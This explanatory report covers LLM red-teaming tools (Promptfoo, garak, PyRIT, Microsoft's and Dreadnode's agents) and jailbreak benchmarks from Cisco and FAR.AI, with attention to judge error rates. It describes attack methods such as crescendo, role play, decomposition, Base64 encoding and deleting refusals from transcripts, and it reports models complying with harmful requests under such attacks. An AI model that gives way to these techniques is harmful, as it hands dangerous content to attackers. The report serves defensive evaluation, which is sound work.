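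Promptfoo had 23 employees. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, its founders, Webster and D'Angelo, wrote that more than 350,000 developers had used the tool, with 130,000 of them active each month, and that it had users at more than a quarter of the Fortune 500. They also promised to keep supporting models from many providers.

The deal was announced subject to the usual closing conditions, but it appears to have closed within a week. In a README update dated 16 March, Promptfoo wrote that it "has joined OpenAI", and the current README describes it as part of OpenAI.

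So far the company has kept its promise about the code. The tool still has its MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and modify it, and Agent Security Index recorded a new release on 25 October 2026. OpenAI also offers enterprise customers a managed service called OpenAI Red Teaming. OpenAI's *Red teaming* restricts the service to assets that customers own or are expressly authorised to test, and refers readers who want an open-source tool to Promptfoo. OpenAI doesn't say there whether the managed service runs on Promptfoo's code.

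The published privacy terms don't seem to have changed since the deal closed. Promptfoo last updated its privacy notice on 13 March, between the announcement and the README update, and the notice mentions OpenAI only as an example of a model provider. But it already allowed Promptfoo to disclose personal information to its corporate group and to a buyer, so it covered OpenAI once OpenAI owned the company. Business customers would have to check their own contracts.

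### Can a provider's subsidiary test its rivals?

Promptfoo's users included teams at Anthropic and Google, according to its website. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* argues that developers adopted the tool understanding that no single vendor owned it. Sacra's *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition*, a market-research note, predicts that companies using several providers' models may now prefer a neutral supplier such as SPLX. TinyFish, a software vendor, objects in its newsletter that OpenAI has announced no barrier between the open-source project and its own commercial products.

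The default settings raise a confidentiality concern. If the bank uses them, an OpenAI subsidiary receives attacks on a product built on Claude, along with Claude's replies and the verdicts. Records from thousands of customers could show where a competitor's model is weak and what businesses use it for.

OpenAI has a use for attack records. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that the company trains an attacking model, GPT-Red, and has used its attacks to train every release since GPT-5.3. This suggests that OpenAI has less need for customers' attacks, because GPT-Red can produce as many as the company is willing to pay for. Descriptions of customers' applications would be harder for OpenAI to produce itself, so the bank may have more reason to worry than Anthropic does. There is no public evidence that OpenAI has used Promptfoo's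 test content to train models or to study competitors.

Customers may also doubt the scores. TinyFish says Promptfoo's default grader runs on GPT-5. If that grader were more lenient with OpenAI's models than with Claude, a comparison between them would favour OpenAI, even if nobody intended it. A customer can check for this by having another company's model grade a sample of the same replies.

Promptfoo's code is open, and customers can run it locally. Anyone can read the code to see what it sends, choose another grader, or continue an independent version if OpenAI neglects the project. But the models behind the hosted plugins run on Promptfoo's servers, where customers can't inspect them, and an independent version of the code wouldn't include them.

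Running the tool "locally" doesn't necessarily keep data from OpenAI either. The simplest alternative to Promptfoo's servers is an OpenAI API key, followed by a ChatGPT subscription. To keep its tests from OpenAI, the bank would have to use another company's models, or run its own, for both generation and grading. It would also have to turn off telemetry and avoid the forms and cloud features. It would then lose `bola` and the finance plugins, and would have to write those tests by hand or pay OpenAI's subsidiary for the on-premises version.

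## Open-source scanners and their verdicts: garak and PyRIT

A customer that doesn't want to give a testing vendor its API keys or test content can install an open-source scanner instead. Two of the most widely used are garak, which Nvidia maintains, and PyRIT, from Microsoft's AI red team. Both are free, and because their code is public, outside researchers have been able to check how often the tools' judges are wrong.

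### One harmless probe in garak

garak works like Nmap, a program that security staff use to scan networks. Nmap sends packets to computers and analyses the responses, while garak sends prompts to a model and analyses the replies. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), in *garak*, divide the program into four main parts, called generators, probes, detectors and buffs.

A probe is a set of prompts that tests for one weakness. Many probes contain offensive or dangerous requests, but the one for package hallucination contains only requests for ordinary code, to test whether the model recommends software packages that don't exist. An invented name is a security risk because an attacker can publish malicious code under it for developers to install.

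To run this probe against an OpenAI model, the customer stores its provider key in an environment variable and types a command such as:

```
python -m garak --target_type openai --target_name gpt-6-astra --probes packagehallucination.Python
```

The target settings select the generator, which connects to the target. According to garak's *Key Concepts and Classes*, a generator takes a prompt, returns the output, and handles authentication and connection problems. garak includes generators for OpenAI, Hugging Face, Cohere and other services. It also has a general one for web addresses, so a customer can test its finished application as well as the model alone.

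Suppose one prompt asks for Python code that converts a recipe from cups to grams. The probe passes the prompt to the generator, which sends it to the chat-completion endpoint and stores the reply. The model writes a short program that begins with `import cupgrams`, although nobody has published a package with that name.

A detector then examines the reply. Each garak probe specifies its detectors, and this probe's detector looks up package names on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. It doesn't find `cupgrams`, so it records a hit, meaning the target failed.

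Even this simple lookup can give the wrong verdict. If an attacker has already registered `cupgrams` on PyPI, the detector passes the reply, although a developer who followed the model's advice would install the attacker's code. A detector that compared names too literally could also flag the popular package PyYAML, because programs import it as `yaml`.

Buffs are optional and change a prompt before the generator sends it. A buff might put the recipe request in lower case, paraphrase it, or translate it into another language and back. A model that recommends only real packages for the original request might invent one for the paraphrase. A buff can also show whether a model that refuses a harmful request in plain English will answer it in an encoding such as Base64, which writes data as letters, digits and a few symbols.

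Most probes send a fixed list of prompts, but garak also has an adaptive one. Its attacking model was trained on conversations in which other models failed, and it writes each new message in response to the target's last reply.

At the end of a run, garak produces a log of every prompt, reply and verdict, a separate "hitlog" of the successful attacks, and a summary that opens in a web browser. garak can request several replies to each prompt, and its pooled success rate counts every reply separately, whereas Prisma AIRS counts an attack once even if several attempts succeed. garak also offers hit@k, a measure for an attacker who can make k attempts.

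### PyRIT's parts

PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool, leaves more work to its user than garak does. In *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024) recommend garak to teams that want a large set of ready-made tests, and PyRIT to teams that want to build their own. PyRIT users can edit the instructions for both the attacking model and the judge, but they need some skill at writing prompts to do it well.

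A target in PyRIT is a connection to the system under test, much like a generator in garak. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) lists OpenAI, Azure, Anthropic, Google and Hugging Face among the services PyRIT supports, along with custom addresses. PyRIT's converters do the same job as garak's buffs. They can translate a prompt, encode it or put it inside a role play, and a user can apply several in a row.

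PyRIT evaluates replies with scorers, which may use a language model, a Microsoft content-safety service or the user's own rule. Some scorers return true or false, while others return a rating from 1 to 5 or a number between 0 and 1. If the result is a number, someone has to choose the threshold for success. Two teams could report different success rates from identical scores, since a reply that scores 0.6 passes a threshold of 0.5 but not one of 0.7.

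For a multi-turn attack, PyRIT connects these parts in a loop. Suppose the bank from the Promptfoo example wants to know whether its chatbot will reveal the £8,000 limit above which it holds transfers. The attacking model opens with a general question about sending money abroad. PyRIT passes the question to the chatbot, and the scorer checks whether the answer reveals the limit. If it doesn't, the attacking model uses the answer to write a follow-up, perhaps asking why a friend's payment took so long. The loop ends when the scorer reports a success or the conversation reaches its maximum length.

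One method, Crescendo, starts with harmless questions and escalates gradually. Another, Tree of Attacks with Pruning, develops several versions of an attack at once and drops the least promising ones.

Because the scorer's result also determines whether the conversation continues, its mistakes affect the attack itself. If it wrongly reports a success on the third turn, PyRIT stops, and the bank never learns whether the chatbot would have revealed the limit on the fifth. If it misses a real success, the attack continues and uses more tokens, though the scorer can still detect a success on a later turn.

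### Microsoft's packaged version

Microsoft has built PyRIT into the AI Red Teaming Agent, part of Foundry, its platform for developing AI applications. The agent supplies the prompts, an attacking model and the judges, so customers don't have to assemble them. It sends each harmful request to the target directly, then tries versions that PyRIT's converters have altered.

The agent can run on the customer's machine or in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's *Run AI Red Teaming Agent in the cloud* limits cloud runs to three kinds of target:

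- models deployed in a Foundry project
- models deployed through Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's hosted version of OpenAI's service
- agents built and hosted in Foundry, if they are of the "prompt" or "container" type

A customer therefore has to run the scanner locally to test a model it calls directly through OpenAI's or Anthropic's API, an application on its own servers, or a model on a laptop.

Local runs cover fewer risks than cloud runs. Microsoft offers seven categories of test in both, including violent content, self-harm and insecure code. Three more categories apply only to agents and run only in the cloud. They test whether an agent takes prohibited actions, leaks sensitive data or departs from its assigned task. A company whose agent runs outside Foundry therefore can't use this product for those three tests. Some Foundry agents don't qualify either, because the product doesn't support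 browser automation or calls to the customer's own functions.

In cloud runs, Microsoft removes the attack prompts from the results so that staff don't have to read harmful text. But it also warns that its judges can produce false positives and advises customers to review the results before acting on them. This review is harder without the prompts, because a reply such as "Yes, that should work" could be harmless or harmful depending on the request.

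### How judges go wrong

The simplest judges look for particular words or phrases in the reply. One detector in garak has a list of refusal phrases taken from old ChatGPT conversations and counts any reply that contains none of them as a jailbreak, even if the model refused in other words. This is a particular risk with newer models, which may not phrase refusals as ChatGPT did then.

String matching can also miss successful attacks. Brokman and colleagues describe a reply that Giskard, another open-source scanner, marked as safe because the word "unethical" counted as a sign of refusal. The model had in fact said it was willing to produce unethical content. In another case, garak missed a jailbreak because its check required a colon after the name of the model's character, and the model had left the colon out.

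Trained classifiers are models that have learned from labelled examples to recognise one kind of text. garak uses them to detect toxic language and misleading claims, among other things. They don't need an exact phrase, so a missing colon usually won't change the result, but the result may depend more on a reply's tone than on what the reply would help someone do. A toxicity classifier might flag an answer that quotes an insult to explain why it is hurtful, but pass polite advice on how to frighten a neighbour into moving house.

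A language-model judge applies written instructions to the attack and the reply together, so it can take context into account. garak uses one to decide whether an attack has misused an agent's tools. Such judges sometimes misapply their instructions. In a multi-turn attack that Brokman and colleagues examined, the target wrote two answers to the same question, one refusing and one complying. The judge flagged the harmful information in the second answer but treated any refusal as making the attack a failure.

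Language-model judges can also make a safe model look unsafe. Before one test, Giskard had a model write the requirements for a good reply, and one of them was that the reply should include a way for users to report problems. The target correctly refused to help hack a school's computers, but the judge marked the refusal as a failure because it didn't offer a reporting mechanism. Nobody at the customer would have asked for that requirement. PyRIT and Giskard do at least make the judge explain its verdicts, which let the researchers trace both errors.

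### The 2024 comparison

Brokman and colleagues at Fujitsu compared garak, PyRIT, Giskard and CyberSecEval, a Meta tool that focuses on insecure and malicious code. They ran about 5,000 attack prompts from the four scanners against Llama 3, Command R, Mistral Small and GPT-4o. They labelled more than 1,000 replies by hand and compared the scanners' verdicts with those labels.

The scanners gave very different pictures of the same model. These are their results for jailbreaks against GPT-4o:

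| Scanner | Prompts | Reported success rate | Margin of error from the judge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| garak | 802 | 55.0% | 16.8 points |
| CyberSecEval | 251 | 48.6% | 14.3 points |
| PyRIT | 310 | 9.0% | 8.9 points |
| Giskard | 90 | 7.8% | 3.1 points |

The judges' errors don't explain the whole gap. Even if garak's figure is too high by its full margin of error and PyRIT's is too low by its own, the corrected figures are 38% and 18%. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the attacks, since each scanner uses its own.

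The scanners didn't rank the models in the same order either. Command R was the weakest of the four models in garak's jailbreak tests, with an attack success rate of 73%, but the second strongest in PyRIT's, at 8%. A customer choosing a model in 2024 could have judged Command R weak or strong depending on which scanner it used.

The largest margin in the comparison was about 26 points, for garak's tests of biased and otherwise inappropriate text on Command R. According to the researchers, this corresponds to a 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks. They concluded that language-model judges were the most reliable overall and that PyRIT's were the best. That ranking is uncertain because some of the error figures for PyRIT are impossibly small for the number of prompts used. PyRIT's multi-turn tests also had margins of about 17 and 23 points on two of the four models.

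These results are now mainly of historical interest. The tests used garak 0.9, and by October 2026 garak had reached a pre-release of version 0.17.2. PyRIT was also at an early stage then, and newer models have since replaced all four targets.

### What a small judge error does to a low success rate

Even a judge much better than most 2024 judges can distort the result when few attacks succeed. Suppose a scanner sends 1,000 attacks and 20 (2%) truly succeed. The judge catches 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 5% of the failures.

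The judge correctly reports 18 successes but also marks 49 of the 980 failed attacks as successful. The report therefore lists 67 successes, nearly three quarters of them false, and gives a success rate of 6.7%, more than three times the true rate of 2%.

The calculation also works as a formula, where *p* is the true success rate, *s* is the share of successes the judge catches, and *f* is the share of failures it wrongly flags:

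reported rate = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

With the same judge, a model that resists every attack would still score 5.0%. If the customer fixed half of the real weaknesses, the true rate would fall from 2% to 1%, but the reported rate would fall only from 6.7% to about 5.9%. For a very weak model, the errors nearly cancel out, so a true rate of 30% would appear as 30.5%. A judge that is adequate for finding weak models can therefore be nearly useless for comparing models that resist most attacks.

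A customer who knows the judge's error rates can calculate the true rate from the reported one. Subtracting the 5% false-positive rate from the reported 6.7% and dividing by 0.85, the difference between the 90% detection rate and 5%, gives a true rate of 2%. But this correction needs precise error rates. If the customer believed that the judge wrongly flagged 4% of acceptable responses, the calculation would give about 3.1%, and with 6%, about 0.8%.

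Checking by hand is often simpler. Someone who reads the 67 flagged replies will find 18 real successes. The judge missed two others, but finding them would mean reading up to 933 unflagged replies.

### Newer work on judge reliability

garak's developers now measure some of its detectors against replies that people and language models have labelled. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* reports precision, the share of flagged replies that are real failures, and recall, the share of real failures that the detector flags. It combines them in an F1 score, calculated as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and calls a detector "excellent" if the score is above 0.8.

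The label may not hold in an actual scan, because precision depends on how common real failures are. If half of the labelled replies were failures, the judge in the example above would have a precision of 95% and an F1 score of 0.92, which is "excellent". In the scan where only 2% of attacks succeed, the same judge has a precision of 27% and an F1 score of 0.41, just inside the "moderate" band.

garak can include a detector's measured errors in the confidence interval around a success rate. If nobody has measured the detector, garak assumes that it is perfect. The interval then covers only the luck of the sample, and a narrow one can surround a badly wrong figure.

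Research since 2024 has treated the problem as general. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many conclusions about which system is safer rest on success rates that are invalid or not comparable. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) shows that scanners' reported success rates change with the judge. Its method uses disagreements to identify unreliable judges that need replacing, then adds a verification step that estimates a judge's reliability and corrects its results. Human labels supported the accuracy of that step.

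A second judge costs money, so it makes sense to use one where verdicts matter most, such as on every reported success. Agreement between two judges is only limited evidence that they are right, because two language models can make the same mistakes. Detecting those shared mistakes still requires human verdicts on a sample.

### Testing the model and its filter together

A perfect judge would still not tell a customer which safeguard had stopped an attack. In *Red-teaming a RAG app with the Azure AI Evaluation SDK*, Fox (2025) used Microsoft's agent to test a demonstration chatbot for a fictional outdoor-equipment shop. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which an application looks up relevant documents, here product descriptions, and gives them to the model along with the user's question. Fox, who works at Microsoft, ran the chatbot on three models and published the results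 on 14 August 2025:

| Model | Where it ran | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---:|
| gpt-4o-mini | Azure OpenAI | 0% |
| llama3.1:8b | Ollama | 2% |
| hermes3:3b | Ollama | 12.5% |

Ollama is a program for running models on your own computer. Newer models have replaced all three, so the figures are of little use for judging the models a customer would use today, but the difference in set-up still matters.

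Azure put a content filter around gpt-4o-mini that checked both prompts and replies. The filter caught many of the attacks, and the chatbot then showed a message saying the content had been flagged. The 0% result therefore describes gpt-4o-mini and Azure's filter together. Fox expected gpt-4o-mini to score 0% on OpenAI's own service too, because of the model's safety training, but didn't test this.

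Very different models can have the same overall success rate. Suppose a scanner sends 1,000 attacks to each of two models. The first complies with 100 of them, but a filter blocks 90 of those replies. The second complies with 10, and its filter blocks none, so both have a success rate of 1%. If the customer moved both models to a host without a filter, the rate would be 10% for the first and 1% for the second.

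*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025) argues that AI companies should test models both before and after applying safeguards. Customers usually can't do this through a provider's API because they can't remove all of the provider's protections. They can count how many attacks the provider's filter stopped, but not learn how the model would have answered them. The success rate of attacks against the model and filter together is more relevant to a customer that will always use the two together, but it is misleading when quoted as a property of the model.

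Fox's test was also small. For hermes3:3b, 7 of 56 attacks succeeded (12.5%), and five of those successes concerned self-harm. If the other scans were the same size, the 2% for llama3.1:8b was a single success. A target with a true attack success rate of 5% would have about a 6% chance of resisting all 56 attacks, so the results can't establish that gpt-4o-mini was safer than llama3.1:8b.

At least one of the seven successes is doubtful. The agent asked how to make a gun from carbon fibre, and the chatbot recommended a satellite navigation device from the shop's catalogue, while noting that it wasn't suitable for making a gun. The judge counted this as a success because the chatbot had tried to answer. If it were counted as a failure, the rate would be 6 out of 56, or 10.7%.

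### An agent that assembles the tests

PyRIT and garak still require someone to choose the attacks, settings and judges. Dheekonda and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode have built an agent that makes these choices. The user describes a goal in ordinary English, and the agent chooses from more than 45 attack methods, 450 ways of altering a prompt and 130 scorers. It then writes a Python program, runs it and summarises the results. The user can also ask for changes in ordinary English, such as longer conversations.

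In the May 2026 paper, the company reports testing Meta's Llama 4 Scout with 68 harmful or discriminatory goals. The agent ran 674 attacks, comprising 7,727 attempts, in about three hours, and nobody wrote any code. The company reports a success rate of 85%.

That 85% appears to include many refusals. It comes from the 573 "findings" the agent recorded across 674 attacks, but the paper classes only 401 of the attacks as full jailbreaks and 20 as partial compliance, with the other 253 as refusals. The full and partial successes total 421, so the remaining 152 findings must come from refusals. That is also the number of findings with low severity scores. Counting only full jailbreaks gives 59.5%, and adding partial compliance gives 62.5%.

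The individual verdicts may also be unreliable because the same model, Kimi K2, wrote the attacks and judged the replies. Its verdicts may have been too lenient on replies that matched its own criteria for success. Dreadnode lets users correct verdicts by hand, but the paper doesn't report an error rate for the judge in this test.

The three hours are good evidence that the agent can assemble and run a large test quickly, but weaker evidence for the paper's claim that it reduces weeks of work to hours, because no human team did the same test. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't compared the agent's choice of attacks with an expert's, and they expect a full assessment to take days. An agent that chose poor attacks could still produce a tidy report, and a customer without red-teaming experience would have trouble noticing.

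### What stays on the customer's machine

As with Promptfoo's program, customers who run garak or PyRIT don't have to give a testing vendor their own provider key, although a malicious package on the customer's machine could still steal it.

The customer also has more control over who sees the replies. garak's string detectors run locally, as can its classifiers once downloaded. If the bank used only these, no outside company would receive the chatbot's answers for judging. Some detectors need a connection, such as the one that looks up package names on PyPI.

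The target's provider receives as much data as before, and if another company's API runs the attacking or judging model, that company receives all of that model's input. PyRIT's users often rely on such outside models because its multi-turn attacks need language models and many customers can't run a capable one themselves.

Microsoft's agent still uses Microsoft's services when it is run locally. When Fox tested the models on Ollama, the attacking model ran in Azure. The replies probably went there too, since the agent uses Foundry's evaluators to grade them. Dreadnode's test also relied on an outside company, Groq, which hosted the target, the attacker and the judge. Dreadnode's agent normally uploads its findings to Dreadnode's own platform.

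A customer that keeps everything local is responsible for storing it safely. garak's log contains every prompt and reply, and its hitlog lists the attacks that worked. No vendor will delete these files after a fixed period. If the customer chooses, garak can also send successful attacks to the AI Vulnerability Database, an open archive. This helps other testers, but sharing an attack before fixing the weakness could give others instructions for attacking the customer's product.

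## Cisco's 2026 test of fifteen closed models in single messages and conversations

Customers choosing a model can also consult published comparisons. On 27 May 2026, the networking company Cisco published a test of fifteen closed models, whose weights their providers keep private. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) reports how often attacks on each model succeeded in single messages and in conversations, where the attacker could respond to a refusal and try again.

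The test covered GPT-5.2 and three sizes of GPT-5.4 from OpenAI, five Claude models from Anthropic, three Nova models from Amazon, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and Grok 4.1 Fast from xAI. Grok counts twice because Cisco tested it with reasoning on and off.

Cisco sells AI security products and says the findings will inform one of them, AI Defense. It also works with two of the providers it tested. Cisco's *Shields up* mentions access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, and Chang and Varakantam (2026) announced in November, in *Cisco AI Defense to Add Anthropic’s Claude Mythos for AI Red Teaming*, that Cisco would add an Anthropic model to its red-teaming product.

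### The prompts, the judge and the set-up

Each model received 2,006 single-turn prompts, for a total of 30,090. Cisco's threat-research team chose a mixture of prompts for broad coverage and prompts with high success rates, and included difficult ones on sensitive subjects such as violence and self-harm. The results therefore reflect a hard set of attacks, and Conley and Chang warn against treating them as estimates of how often models fail in ordinary use. They don't say which models the high success rates came from. If many of the prompts had first worked on one provider's models, that provider may have been at a disadvantage.

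Conley and Chang don't describe the judge either. They used the verdicts recorded in Cisco's data without rechecking them and treated the mix of automated and human review as outside the report's scope. This omission matters most for the lowest failure rates. Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 2.19% of the single-turn prompts, or 44 of 2,006. A judge that wrongly flagged 2% of safe replies would produce about 40 failures even if the model had resisted every attack.

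Cisco tested the models without the system prompts and extra filters of a finished product, but some of the providers' own filters may still have been active. Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley, who introduced Cisco's public leaderboard of models, caution that some cloud services have built-in filters that a tester can't turn off. Such a filter could partly explain a low rate, as it did when Fox tested gpt-4o-mini on Azure.

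Cisco had run smaller tests before. In January 2025, Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania used an automated jailbreaking method on DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and got it to comply with all 50 harmful requests they tried. The assessment cost less than $50. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) reports a later test of eight open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Attacks succeeded 13% of the time on average in single messages and 64% in conversations. The paper describes the increase as two- to tenfold, but its figures for individual models range from 1.7- to 8.5-fold. GPT-3.5 Turbo, by then an old model, wrote the conversational attacks and judged the replies. Cisco doesn't say whether it used the same model in 2026.

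### Attacks and conversations

The 2026 test included 6,986 multi-turn attacks in 1,456 conversations, or about 4.8 per conversation. An equal split would give each of the fifteen models about 466 attacks and 97 conversations. Conley and Chang define an attack as an interactive attempt in which the attacker can adapt over several turns, but they don't explain how several such attempts fit into one conversation.

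The earlier study tried five strategies on each of 96 harmful goals. If the new test had a similar design, a "conversation" is probably a group of about five attempts at the same goal, each using a different strategy. The attacks may instead have followed one another in a single continuous chat.

The published rate is the share of attacks that succeeded, which could be much lower than the share of conversations in which at least one did. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 24.68% of the time, or in about 115 of 466 attempts. Those successes could have occurred in as few as about 24 of the 97 conversations, or in all 97. A customer worried about persistent attackers would want to know the actual number, which can't be calculated from the rate.

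### How a program holds a hostile conversation

In an adaptive attack, a program runs a loop like PyRIT's, in which an attacking model writes each message in response to the target's last reply. The program resends the whole transcript every time, so its second request to the target contains the opening message, the target's reply and the follow-up.

The program usually keeps another copy of the transcript for the attacking model, with the roles reversed. A message labelled "user" in the target's copy is labelled "assistant" in the attacker's, because the attacking model wrote it. If the program mixes up the two copies, the attacking model may start answering its own questions.

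Because the program controls the transcript, it can also delete a refusal and try a different message from the same point. The target receives a history in which it never refused. An attacker using a consumer chat product could do this only if the product let users edit or regenerate earlier turns. Tests that delete refusals will probably report higher success rates than tests that keep them, and Conley and Chang don't say which method Cisco used.

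Resending the transcript also makes conversations more expensive. If prompts and replies are 200 tokens each and every attack takes five exchanges, 466 attacks use 2.33 million input tokens, while the 2,006 single-turn prompts use only about 400,000. This is one reason to run fewer attacks in conversations than in single messages.

Conley and Chang compare five families of strategy:

- role play, in which the attacker gives the model or the user a persona
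- contextual ambiguity, which obscures the purpose of a request
- refusal reframing, which presents a refused request in a different light
- decomposition, which splits a task into harmless-looking parts and later combines the answers
- crescendo, the gradual escalation that PyRIT also offers

These methods spread the harm over several messages. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026), a paper on defences against such attacks, explains that no single message would then be flagged on its own, so its filter takes the conversation into account.

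Success rates varied less by strategy than by model. Across all models, they ranged from 20.0% for crescendo to 29.9% for role play. But within every strategy, the most vulnerable model's rate was at least 79 percentage points higher than the least vulnerable model's.

### The results

The table lists the models from highest to lowest multi-turn rate. The three single-turn rates marked "about" are calculated from combined leaderboard scores that the engineer Pini Shvartsman quotes in *Cisco Built an LLM Security Leaderboard*. For two Claude models, the table gives the range for the whole Claude family.

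| Model | Single-turn success rate | Multi-turn success rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.2–3.6% | 13.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2–3.6% | 13.4% |
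| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 2.6% | 13.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | about 9.6% | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | about 9.6% | 12.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

The order near the bottom is uncertain. With about 466 attacks per model, the 95% margin of error is roughly 3 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4 points for GPT-5.4, so the six models between 11% and 14% are effectively tied. The real margins are probably wider, because this calculation treats every attack as independent, but attacks on the same goal are likely to succeed or fail together.

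The figures are even less precise for particular subjects. Most categories have only five attacks per model, so a model's rate in them can change only in steps of 20 percentage points. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) gives an 88% success rate in its headline. That matches the May report's rate for Grok without reasoning, but the May rate covers every category of attack, so it is weak evidence about biological weapons in particular.

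Many of the tested models now have successors. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, a ranking from another security vendor, includes Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Grok 4.7, and OpenAI's API example now uses GPT-6 Astra. Some models, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, already had newer versions in Cisco's test. The newer version wasn't always more resistant. Opus 4.6 had higher attack success rates than Opus 4.5 in both single messages and conversations.

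### Grok with reasoning on and off

Reasoning mode lets a model work through a request in intermediate text before answering. When Cisco turned it on, Grok's multi-turn rate fell from 88.3% to 43.5% and its single-turn rate from 34.2% to 24.0%. Cisco used the same prompt banks and test software both times, so the setting is the most likely cause.

Conley and Chang don't investigate why it helped. The intermediate text may let the model connect the latest message with earlier ones and work out where the conversation is going. That would help most against attacks spread over several turns, where the rate fell furthest.

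Even with reasoning on, Grok had the third-highest multi-turn rate in the test. DeepSeek R1, also a reasoning model, had failed all 50 of Cisco's requests the year before. Cisco compared results with reasoning on and off only for Grok, so a customer can't assume that turning on reasoning would halve the rate for Claude or GPT.

The danger for customers is changing this setting without repeating the test. A developer might turn reasoning off to get faster and cheaper replies while still using Grok 4.1 Fast. A security report from before the change would then describe a much more resistant target than the one in use. Press coverage could add to the confusion, because Infosecurity Magazine's *All Major LLMs Exposed to Multi-Turn Manipulation, Warn Researchers* wrongly reports that reasoning made Grok more vulnerable.

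### Do single-turn scores misrank models?

Conley and Chang argue that organisations choosing models by single-turn scores could misrank them by a wide margin. Some pairs in the table support this. Nova 2 Lite and Grok without reasoning have almost the same single-turn rate, about 34%, but multi-turn rates of 8% and 88%. Attacks in single messages succeeded less often against GPT-5.4 than against GPT-5.4 Mini (2.7% against about 9.6%), but attacks in conversations succeeded twice as often.

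The single-turn scores are still useful. The rank correlation between single-turn and multi-turn rates is about 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. All seven models with single-turn rates below 5% stayed below 25% in conversations, and none of them was among the three models with the highest multi-turn rates.

The differences are harder to attribute to conversation itself, because Cisco didn't send the models the same requests in both formats. The single-turn attacks were most successful at getting hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, while the multi-turn categories include murder and prompt extraction. A model that swears readily but refuses to help with violence could do badly in the single-turn test and well in the multi-turn test. This may partly explain why the three Nova models had lower rates in conversations.

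A conversation also gives the attacker more chances. If each message succeeded 2.19% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5's single-turn failure rate, then at least one of five independent messages would succeed with a probability of 1 − 0.9781⁵, or 10.5%. That is close to the model's multi-turn rate of 11.2%. The same calculation for GPT-5.4 gives 13.0%, about half its actual multi-turn rate of 24.7%, so the attacker may have gained more from adapting to GPT-5.4's replies. These comparisons are rough because the prompts differed and repeated attempts are rarely independent.

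*Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) separates these effects better because it compared the same attacks as single messages and as conversations. The average success rates were 21.0% for single messages and 24.1% for conversations, a much smaller gap than Cisco found for most of the models that did worse in conversations. The results varied by model, however. For Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful attacks worked only as conversations and 8.3% only as single messages. For GPT-3.5, a third worked only as single messages and none worked only as conversations. Both models are now obsolete, but the study shows that either format can succeed where the other fails, even when the request stays the same.

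Conley and Chang recommend manually reviewing any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 points. This rule would flag eight of the fifteen, including Nova 2 Lite, which had the lowest multi-turn rate. It would not flag a model that failed 80% of attacks in both formats. The rule identifies models whose single-turn score is a poor guide, but the multi-turn rate itself is more useful to a customer concerned about persistent attackers.

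### Using the results for a customer's application

The bank from the earlier examples could use Cisco's results to shortlist models, but not to predict how its chatbot will behave. Cisco tested the models without the bank's system prompt, tools or filters. It also measured whether they would produce generally forbidden content, whereas the bank wants to know whether its chatbot will reveal another customer's balance or the £8,000 transfer limit.

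Chang told Help Net Security, in *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, that guardrails reduce the risk without eliminating it and that the base model "sets the floor" for any production system. How much guardrails reduce the risk depends on the application, and Cisco's test can't show this. A filter that reads whole conversations might stop most crescendo attacks, while a system prompt that tells the model to be as accommodating as possible might make them easier.

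To find out whether conversations create an extra risk for its own product, the bank could write 50 goals that matter to it and test each with five separate single-message attempts, then with one five-message conversation. The attacker would get five messages per goal either way, so the bank could compare the number of goals achieved under each method. The bank would need to use the model snapshot and reasoning setting it plans to run, and have someone check the verdicts. It should also send ordinary customer questions to check that the chatbot still answers them, because one that refused everything would resist every attack.

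The bank should then look at the results for each kind of attack separately. *APort Vault* (2026) tested whether attackers could get AI agents to make unauthorized payments. Across most of the test's difficulty levels, attacks with forged receipts succeeded once in 2,184 single-turn attempts and 112 times in 2,183 multi-turn attempts. Attacks that asked directly for a transfer succeeded once in 13,188 single-turn attempts and three times in 12,730 multi-turn attempts. Almost all of the extra risk from conversations came from forged receipts, which the developers could address by having the application verify receipts before it lets the model make a payment.

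## FAR.AI's leaderboard: the cost of finding a universal jailbreak

Cisco measured how often attacks succeed, but an attacker may need only one that works reliably. On 29 July 2026, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, ranked four models by the cost of finding such an attack. Its method paper, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reports tests of Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 using requests for help with weapons and cyberattacks.

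### What makes a jailbreak universal

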